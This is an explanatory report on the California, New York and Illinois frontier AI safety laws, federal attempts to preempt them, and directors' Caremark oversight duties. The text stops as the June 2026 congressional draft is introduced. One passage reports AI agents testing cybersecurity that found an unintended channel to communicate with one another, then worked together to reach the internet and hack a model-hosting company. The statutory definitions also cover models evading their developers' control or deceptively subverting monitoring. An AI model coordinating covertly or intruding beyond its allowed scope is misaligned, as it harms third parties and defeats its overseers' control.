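# Federal preemption threats to state frontier AI laws and directors' duty to oversee compliance

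## The state frontier AI laws and what it means to preempt them

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's starts to phase in the same day. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. The legal means is preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution.

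Suppose the directors of an AI company meet in mid-December 2026. The company trains very large models, sells access to them nationwide and has taken in more than $500 million this year. By January 1, it must register with a New York state office, have a published safety framework and be able to report a serious incident within 72 hours. Management tells the board that the federal government has tried to override laws like this one and may yet succeed, and asks whether the company can delay the work until the dispute is over. Directors have an oversight duty, often called the Caremark duty, to try in good faith to set up and heed a system for monitoring the company's central legal risks. Whether they may treat the New York law as less than binding depends in part on what the state laws require and what it takes to preempt them.

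### California: SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the country and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

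The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to two tiers of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a model can pass that threshold after its first training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

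Those duties mainly concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
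- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The definition does not cover biased hiring software or bad medical advice to a single patient, however serious the harm to the people affected.

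The central requirement is that a large frontier developer write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the internal governance meant to ensure these processes are carried out. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

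Each company, rather than the legislature, sets its own thresholds and mitigations, and the state can penalize the company for not keeping to them. Before 2026 such frameworks were voluntary. Lawmakers found that the major developers already published them, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws published by the think tank AEI, John Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The design is awkward for directors because a company that makes more specific promises in its framework has more ways to break the law.

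A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card or model card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model, can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

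Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, which the public does not see, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains the case for this rule, which is that labs often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Narayan cites an episode from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents that mostly ran on an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate with one another, then worked together to reach the internet and hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

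SB 53's separate rule on critical safety incidents would not necessarily cover an episode like that one. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the risk has materialized. The only kind of incident that doesn't require harm is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. This behavior must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

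A developer must report a qualifying incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These deadlines apply to all frontier developers, large or not.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A good-faith statement that was reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation.

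The whistleblower part of SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the disclosure. No other part of SB 53 sends information directly to the board, and a director who has received such a disclosure will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

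Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Employees can sue under the whistleblower provisions, and a court can award attorney's fees to those who win. Frontier developers below the revenue line must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

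The penalties are modest for a company in the upper tier, since $1 million is 0.2% of the tier's revenue threshold. However, the statute does not say how to count violations, so the total penalty for a long-running breach is hard to predict.

### New York: the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 and later signed an overhaul to align it with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reports that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and warns that some provisions still differ markedly from California's.

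The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only license other firms' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. The act covers frontier models being developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York State, so a company headquartered in San Francisco that sells its model to New Yorkers is covered. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt for their academic research.

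New York also carries over California's safety framework and transparency report. The required frameworks are nearly identical, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework that satisfies California's law might therefore lack the detail New York requires.

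The deadline for incident reports is much shorter, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. It runs from when a frontier developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. In practice, the company has to decide in advance who has the authority to make that determination, including over a weekend. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

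New York has also added a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contact persons. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model or other material information changes. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. At $365,000 a year, the penalty is small for a large developer. The prohibition matters more, because a company that ignores registration is operating its main product in New York unlawfully.

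The office that collects these filings, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), and its first full-time hire was announced only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so a company's obligations can grow without a new vote in the legislature. A company also needs DIGIT's agreement to submit internal-risk summaries on any schedule other than the standard three months, whereas in California it only has to notify the state of the schedule it has chosen.

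Neither the act nor the state's announcement of the portal names any company that must register, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) observes. Each company has to work out its own status. Because the revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer that first passed $500 million in 2026 enters the upper tier on the day the law takes effect.

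New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, on the same four grounds as in California. Private parties cannot sue under the act. The final text lacks the audit and whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York therefore has no counterpart to California's quarterly disclosures to directors.

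### Illinois: SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines New York's registration, 72-hour deadline and penalties with whistleblower protections similar to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must have a disclosure statement on file from that day. The board in the example above therefore has a second registration to complete if the company's model operates in Illinois. The duty to publish a safety framework starts on January 1, 2028.

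Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside party every year to check its compliance. The auditor and the company must have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report any material deviations from the law's requirements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them the power to act. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

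| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
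| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

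Levi and colleagues describe the result as an emerging patchwork of state-specific laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model that each new state reinforces. The wording of the statutes supports the common model, at least for frontier safety. The thresholds and core definitions match, and a company that writes one detailed framework and reports every incident within 72 hours meets the strictest version of both the framework and reporting rules. The differences add administrative work, with three state bodies, two registrations and an audit, but none of them forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's.

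### What preemption means

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. Regulations that a federal agency issues within the powers Congress has given it can also preempt, or override, state law. A bill that Congress has not passed cannot. A preempted state statute stays on the books, but the state can no longer enforce the preempted part.

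Courts recognize three forms of preemption.

**Express preemption** occurs when Congress bars states, in the text of a statute, from regulating a subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes or services of airlines, so a state cannot cap air fares. A federal statute that barred states from requiring AI developers to have safety frameworks would work the same way. So would a moratorium, which is a federal ban on making or enforcing a class of state laws for a set period. In court, the parties usually argue about whether a particular state law falls within the federal statute's wording.

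**Field preemption** does not require an express statement in a statute. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. In the standard example, nuclear safety, a state may not set its own radiation safety standards for reactors, even stricter ones that a plant could easily meet. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California halt the construction of new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic, but confirmed that regulating their safety was a federal matter. For frontier AI, field preemption would require a federal safety regime extensive enough to occupy the subject.

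**Conflict preemption** applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In a 2011 case, federal law required generic drug makers to use the same warning label as the brand-name drug, while state law required a stronger warning. The makers could not do both, so the Supreme Court held that the state law was preempted. When two laws differ only in strictness, a company can obey both by following the stricter one. If a federal rule gave developers 30 days to report an incident, for example, a company could satisfy both that rule and New York's by reporting within 72 hours. A challenger would have to argue that Congress wanted developers to have the full 30 days and that New York's deadline defeats that purpose.

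Preemption can also be partial. A federal law on incident reporting alone could displace SB 53's 15-day rule but leave its safety framework and whistleblower protections in force. All three state laws have severability clauses, which keep the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part. So a board that hears the state AI laws have been "preempted" needs to know which provisions the federal law displaces.

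SB 53 itself "preempts" city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, if those rules were adopted on or after January 1, 2025. Illinois likewise reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. The word "preempt" can mislead here, because these clauses only settle who regulates within each state and give a company no protection against the state's own law.

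## When a statute triggers directors' oversight duty

SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize the developer, not its directors. The directors' duty comes from the corporate law of the state that chartered the company. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are chartered in Delaware, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). Most of the important decisions on oversight come from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides corporate disputes without a jury, and the Delaware Supreme Court, which hears appeals.

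If the company whose board meets in December has a Delaware charter and loses money because its directors neglect New York's RAISE Act, it may have a claim against them. Boards rarely sue their own members, so a shareholder usually brings the claim on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Such a suit enforces Delaware corporate law, so it can go ahead even though private parties cannot sue under the RAISE Act. They cannot sue under the main federal food safety statute either, yet the best-known oversight case of recent years concerned an ice cream maker's food safety.

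### Two ways to breach the duty

The duty is usually named after Caremark International, a health care company that federal law barred from paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. In August 1994 prosecutors charged that it had paid doctors for referrals, partly through consulting fees and research grants. Shareholders began suing the directors the next day for failing to supervise the employees responsible. During the litigation, Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and agreed to pay about $250 million in fines and reimbursements.

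A 1963 Delaware decision seemed to protect the directors, because it held that a board with no cause for suspicion need not install a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen (1996) read that decision more narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. He held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate, so that news about legal compliance reaches them in time. The system's level of detail is a matter of business judgment, and even a well-designed system will miss some violations. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires.

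Allen thought the claims against Caremark's directors were extremely weak. The company had an internal audit plan, a board ethics committee and a guide to contracts with doctors, which lawyers generally reviewed every year. Experts had told the board that the payments were contestable but lawful. Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing and the company promised closer supervision.

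Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out two ways to breach the duty. Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) quotes the court as holding directors liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Shareholders usually try to prove a conscious failure by pointing to a red flag, meaning a sign of wrongdoing that reached the board and called for a response. Either way, carelessness is not enough, and shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith by knowingly failing to do their job.

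AmSouth, the bank in *Stone*, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to file federally required reports of suspicious transactions, but its directors still won. Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2020), a summary by the directors' own lawyers, describes the compliance system that protected them. AmSouth had a dedicated compliance officer for money laundering, a compliance department of 19 people, and a security department headed by a former Secret Service agent. The board's audit committee oversaw the program every quarter. The system failed, but it had existed before the bank learned that it was under investigation, and no red flag had reached the board.

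### Mission-critical compliance

Until 2019, these decisions seemed to leave directors at little risk of liability as long as their company had some kind of compliance program. That changed with a case about Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015, a listeria outbreak in its plants killed three people. The company recalled every product, halted production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders.

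The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit, reasoning that they were complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls had worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) wrote that food safety was a central compliance issue for a company with a single product. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no process for discussing food safety and no protocol for receiving reports about it. Management had received warnings during a crucial period, but none reached the board. On those facts, a court could infer that the directors had made no good-faith attempt to monitor food safety.

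Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had followed many of the rules for food manufacturers. The court replied that this showed only what management had done. Nominal compliance with federal rules did not imply that the board had its own monitoring system, as Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019) recounts. By the same reasoning, if nobody had arranged for a developer's directors to hear about frontier safety, they could be in breach even if the legal team filed every New York form on time.

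Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) highlights the *Marchand* court's description of food safety as "essential and mission critical", a phrase lawyers have repeated ever since. However, Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argues that *Marchand* was not a major change, because the board's basic obligation was still to try. That seems right about the legal test, but in practice *Marchand* changed where courts look for evidence that the board tried. They now look in the board's own agendas and reports rather than in the company's compliance department.

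### Why enacted law matters so much

Delaware courts avoid judging in hindsight how much business risk directors chose to take. But a company may not treat legal compliance as another business risk, weighing the profits of breaking the law against the fines. A statute also gives the court an existing standard to apply and makes it harder for directors to claim they knew of no duty to act.

The Delaware Court of Chancery drew this line after the 2008 financial crisis, in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). Citigroup had lost heavily on subprime mortgage debt, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored signs of the coming collapse. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. The duty was not meant to punish directors for a "failure to predict the future", in words quoted by the lawyer Cydney Posner. Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court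 Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) notes that one claim survived, concerning the former chief executive's $68 million severance package. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* explains that directors still had to monitor the company for misconduct and illegality. They were not personally liable for misjudging ordinary business risk unless they acted in bad faith.

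The SolarWinds case is closer to an AI developer's situation. SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which exposed up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies. The attack came to light in December 2020, and the share price fell by almost 40%. According to the complaint, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack, and one committee received a single briefing on it. The complaint also said that the company had used the password "solarwinds123" for a time.

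In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company like SolarWinds but still dismissed the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the following year. The shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke any positive law, meaning enacted and enforceable legal rules. They relied on disclosure guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission and a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Neither required the company to take particular security measures. Without such a rule, how much effort to spend on keeping criminals out was a business decision.

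A violated statute would not necessarily have won the case. Glasscock assumed for the sake of argument that the directors had a known duty to act on cybersecurity and still found no bad faith. Two functioning committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and nobody had told the directors about the password. He also doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to the board's conduct. In a 2021 case over a data breach at Marriott, the same court had stressed that the company was the victim of an illegal act, not the perpetrator. Glasscock left open whether directors could ever be liable for failing to monitor business risk alone, and said that no Delaware court had yet imposed such liability.

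An AI developer's safety framework had roughly the same status as the stock exchange's guide until SB 53 made such frameworks binding. In California, a developer must now by law follow the security measures it promises for its unreleased model weights. If hackers stole those weights because the company had skipped the measures, the company would be the victim of a crime but, unlike SolarWinds, would also have violated the statute.

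Some commentators think directors' duty to oversee AI does not depend on a statute. Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* cites the SolarWinds case for the view that the duty can extend to critical risks covered only by non-binding rules. This reads too much into the decision, which dismissed the claim and left the question open. The D&O Diary argues that the duty attaches once AI becomes one of the systems through which a company manages its material risks. It is discussing companies that use AI tools, and it notes that no AI statute neatly sets out what those companies must do. Large frontier developers have had such a statute since January 2026, so a shareholder suing their directors would not need to argue that the duty can arise without one.

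### State rules in oversight cases

The leading cases all involved federal regulation, but nothing in the Delaware test suggests that the duty is limited to federal law. Allen wrote of losses from non-compliance with "applicable legal standards", and the definition of bad faith that Glasscock used includes an intent to violate "applicable positive law". Neither phrase distinguishes federal from state law. Delaware's corporation statute also limits companies to lawful business, which excludes business in New York that violates a valid New York statute.

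State rules were part of the background in each of the major cases. The Caremark shareholders alleged violations of both federal and state health care law, and the company's settlement included agencies in all fifty states. In *Stone*, Alabama's banking department was one of the two regulators that ordered AmSouth to improve its controls, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. Blue Bell's management had nominally followed both state and federal rules.

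In two less famous cases, shareholders sued the directors of UPS and FedEx over continuing cigarette deliveries to consumers, which each company had promised New York's attorney general it would stop. The Court of Chancery dismissed the UPS suit in 2017 and the FedEx suit in 2021, both for lack of facts showing bad faith. The state origin of the promises was no defense in either case. Federal cigarette laws were also involved, so these cases do not show a claim resting on state law alone. Still, it is hard to see a principled reason for a Delaware court to treat SB 53 as a lesser kind of law than a federal food safety rule.

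### What a statute must supply

Delaware cases point to four requirements for a statute to support an oversight claim, though no opinion sets them out as a checklist. A preemption threat affects each requirement differently.

| Requirement | How the frontier laws meet it | Effect of a preemption threat |
|---|---|---|
| Force of law | They are enacted statutes with civil penalties | None, until valid federal law displaces them or a court blocks them |
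| Centrality to the business | They govern how the company develops and releases its models | None |
| Board-level knowledge | Directors learn of the duties from management, and of possible violations from reports such as SB 53's whistleblower disclosures | Could weaken it, if directors sincerely doubt that the law is valid |
| Harm to the company | Violations can lead to penalties, and safety failures to much larger losses | Could weaken it, if the state never collects the penalties |

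How central a frontier AI statute is to a company's business depends more on the company than on the statute. An independent AI lab that earns nearly all its revenue from frontier models resembles Blue Bell, since it has essentially one product, which customers have to trust. A large technology company with a profitable advertising or cloud business has a better argument that frontier safety is one compliance subject among many. That argument gets weaker as AI accounts for more of the company's spending and revenue.

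A board that has discussed whether Congress will override the RAISE Act can hardly claim that it did not know about the Act. But directors can use the dispute over preemption to argue that they did not believe they were disregarding a duty. This argument is stronger if counsel has advised them that the statute is invalid now than if they merely expect Congress to replace it next year.

If the board decides not to comply, the case is no longer really about oversight. In an October 2026 essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Rhee treats a knowing violation of law as a separate form of bad faith.

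Harm is often the hardest requirement for shareholders to meet, because they have to connect the company's loss to both the violation and the board's conduct. A company that files an incident report with New York two days late might face a penalty and some embarrassment. If it failed to follow its own safeguards before a model helped someone carry out a large cyberattack, it could lose billions to lawsuits and lost customers. A preemption threat might spare the company the penalty in both cases, but it would do little to prevent the lawsuits or the loss of customers.

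### How shareholders bring these claims

A shareholder who suspects a failure of oversight usually starts by asking for documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The shareholder in *Marchand* built his complaint on such records, and their omissions were as important as their contents. If several years of board minutes never mention food safety, a court may infer that the board never discussed it.

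Amendments in March 2025 narrowed most of these inspections to formal materials such as minutes and the documents that directors receive, which makes those materials more important to both sides. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) describes board records as the plaintiff's main means of attack and the company's main protection. At a frontier developer, a shareholder could probably request the whistleblower disclosures that directors receive each quarter under SB 53. If the records showed no response to a disclosure, that would be strong evidence that the directors had ignored a red flag.

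The next obstacle is the pleading standard. A claim against the directors belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 requires the shareholder to support this with specific facts before getting the power to question witnesses or demand internal emails. In an oversight case, the facts must usually show that at least half of the current directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The court accepts the stated facts as true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favor, but it will not infer bad faith just because something terrible happened.

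Most Delaware companies also have an exculpation clause in their charters. Section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute allows such a clause to protect directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, including through gross negligence, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under *Stone*, directors who fail to act in good faith breach the duty of loyalty, so the clause does not protect them against a successful oversight claim. It does protect them when a claim shows only carelessness, as in the SolarWinds case.

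Few oversight claims meet this standard. Allen called the theory possibly the hardest in corporate law on which to win a judgment, and Glasscock wrote in 2022 that it remained one of the most difficult claims to get past a motion to dismiss. Showing that the company broke the law is not enough. Morvillo Abramowitz (2018) contrasts two suits against bank directors that followed repeated regulatory problems. A federal court allowed the suit against Wells Fargo's directors to proceed in 2017, while the Court of Chancery dismissed the one against Citigroup's directors later that year.

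Most claims that have survived motions to dismiss since *Marchand* involve heavily regulated products. In 2019 the Court of Chancery allowed a suit over clinical trial rules at the drug company Clovis Oncology. In 2021 it allowed one against Boeing's directors, who had no board-level system for monitoring airplane safety even after two fatal crashes. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Claims that survive a motion to dismiss often settle, so courts rarely decide after a trial whether directors acted in bad faith.

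No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk by mid-May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects judges to examine the board's process rather than the quality of an algorithm. They would consider whether directors tried to understand the system's role, whether anyone reviewed it periodically and whether problems could reach the board. The article also says directors may rely on experts only if they keep checking that their reliance is reasonable. It is about companies that use AI, but the approach suits developers just as well, because a judge can read a committee's minutes without deciding whether a model was dangerous.

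Directors can meet the duty with fairly modest steps, such as assigning frontier compliance to a committee, scheduling regular reports and following up on warnings. SolarWinds' directors did less and escaped liability. A board that set up no system because it expected the federal government to override the state laws would be in a weaker position than those directors, and it would have neglected a statute, which is positive law.

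## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Congress can override the state frontier AI laws at any time by passing a statute that the president signs. Its members have tried repeatedly since May 2025, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ considerably in what they would have replaced the state laws with.

Some proposals would bar states from regulating AI without imposing any federal duties instead. Others would set a federal ceiling, under which companies owe federal duties and states may not add to them. Congress did this for fuel economy in 1975, when it created national standards for cars and barred states from making their own. A federal floor, like the federal minimum wage, also creates federal duties but lets states demand more. Only the bar without federal duties gives a developer less to comply with. A ceiling replaces its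 state obligations with federal ones, while a floor leaves it with both.

| Proposal | Design | State laws it would reach | Duration | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Bar with no replacement | Nearly all AI-specific laws | 10 years | Unenforceable | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Senate rewrite, June 2025 | Bar with no replacement, as a condition of funding | Nearly all AI-specific laws | 10 years, then 5 in a failed compromise | Enforceable if the state gave up the money | Removed in the same vote |
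| Defense bill, late 2025 | No agreed text | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unknown | Leaders dropped it |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Close to a bar with no replacement for frontier safety | Laws on AI development, among others | No end date | Would largely fall | Not a bill |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Ceiling | Laws on model development | 3 years | Would fall at least in part | Frontier provisions reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
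| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling | Catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Would probably fall, except California's whistleblower rules | No floor vote |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Ceiling | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown | No law |
| Revised FRONTIER provisions and SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Floor | None that are stronger than the federal rules | Not applicable | Stronger rules would survive | Summary and outline only |

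### The 2025 moratorium

The first attempt was a clause in the budget bill that the House passed 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The clause exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI, general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and some criminal laws. It contained no federal safety duties.

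SB 53 and the RAISE Act were not yet law, but the clause covered any state AI law, whenever enacted. California and New York could still have passed them but could not have enforced them until 2035. Neither law would have qualified for the exceptions, because both impose documentation duties specifically on AI developers.

The Senate could not adopt this text as written. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Every provision in a reconciliation bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws has none. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for broadband networks.

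The rewritten clause would no longer have preempted state AI laws, because a state could have kept enforcing them by turning down the money. Cruz said the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered grants from the existing $42 billion program. California's share of that program was about $1.9 billion and New York's about $665 million. If Cantwell was right, California would have risked losing a large part of its rural internet budget by enforcing a frontier safety law.

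Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided they did not unduly burden AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have qualified. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later and moved to delete the whole clause. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

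Opposition was weaker than the vote count suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision once he had lost, and within months Republican leaders were looking for another bill in which to include the same idea.

### The defense bill and the White House recommendations

Republicans seeking to override state AI laws settled on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, which makes it a good vehicle for proposals that would fail alone. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that they were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted it in the defense bill, and President Trump publicly urged Congress to act.

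By then SB 53 was law and about six weeks from taking effect. The leaders never agreed on a public text, so no one could tell which of SB 53's provisions were at risk. On November 25, attorneys general from 36 states and territories, both Republicans and Democrats, wrote to congressional leaders opposing the plan. They included Letitia James of New York, whose office enforces the RAISE Act. The attorneys general argued that states needed to be able to respond to AI-generated scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children. In early December the leaders left preemption out of the bill. Within days the president instead signed an executive order against state AI laws, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) recounts.

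In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which it regarded as inherently interstate, and from penalizing developers for what other people do with their models. States would have kept their general laws, including those protecting children, and control over their own purchases of AI. The White House advised against creating a new federal agency to write AI rules, and it proposed no equivalent of the safety framework or the incident report. Its recommendations included some federal protections, such as for child safety, but they came close to barring state rules on catastrophic risk without replacing them.

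Recommendations have no legal force, and members of Congress who wanted preemption were by now attaching duties to it. For example, Sen. Blackburn's proposal, whose full name includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", would also place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

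### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first detailed bipartisan text to combine preemption with rules for frontier developers.

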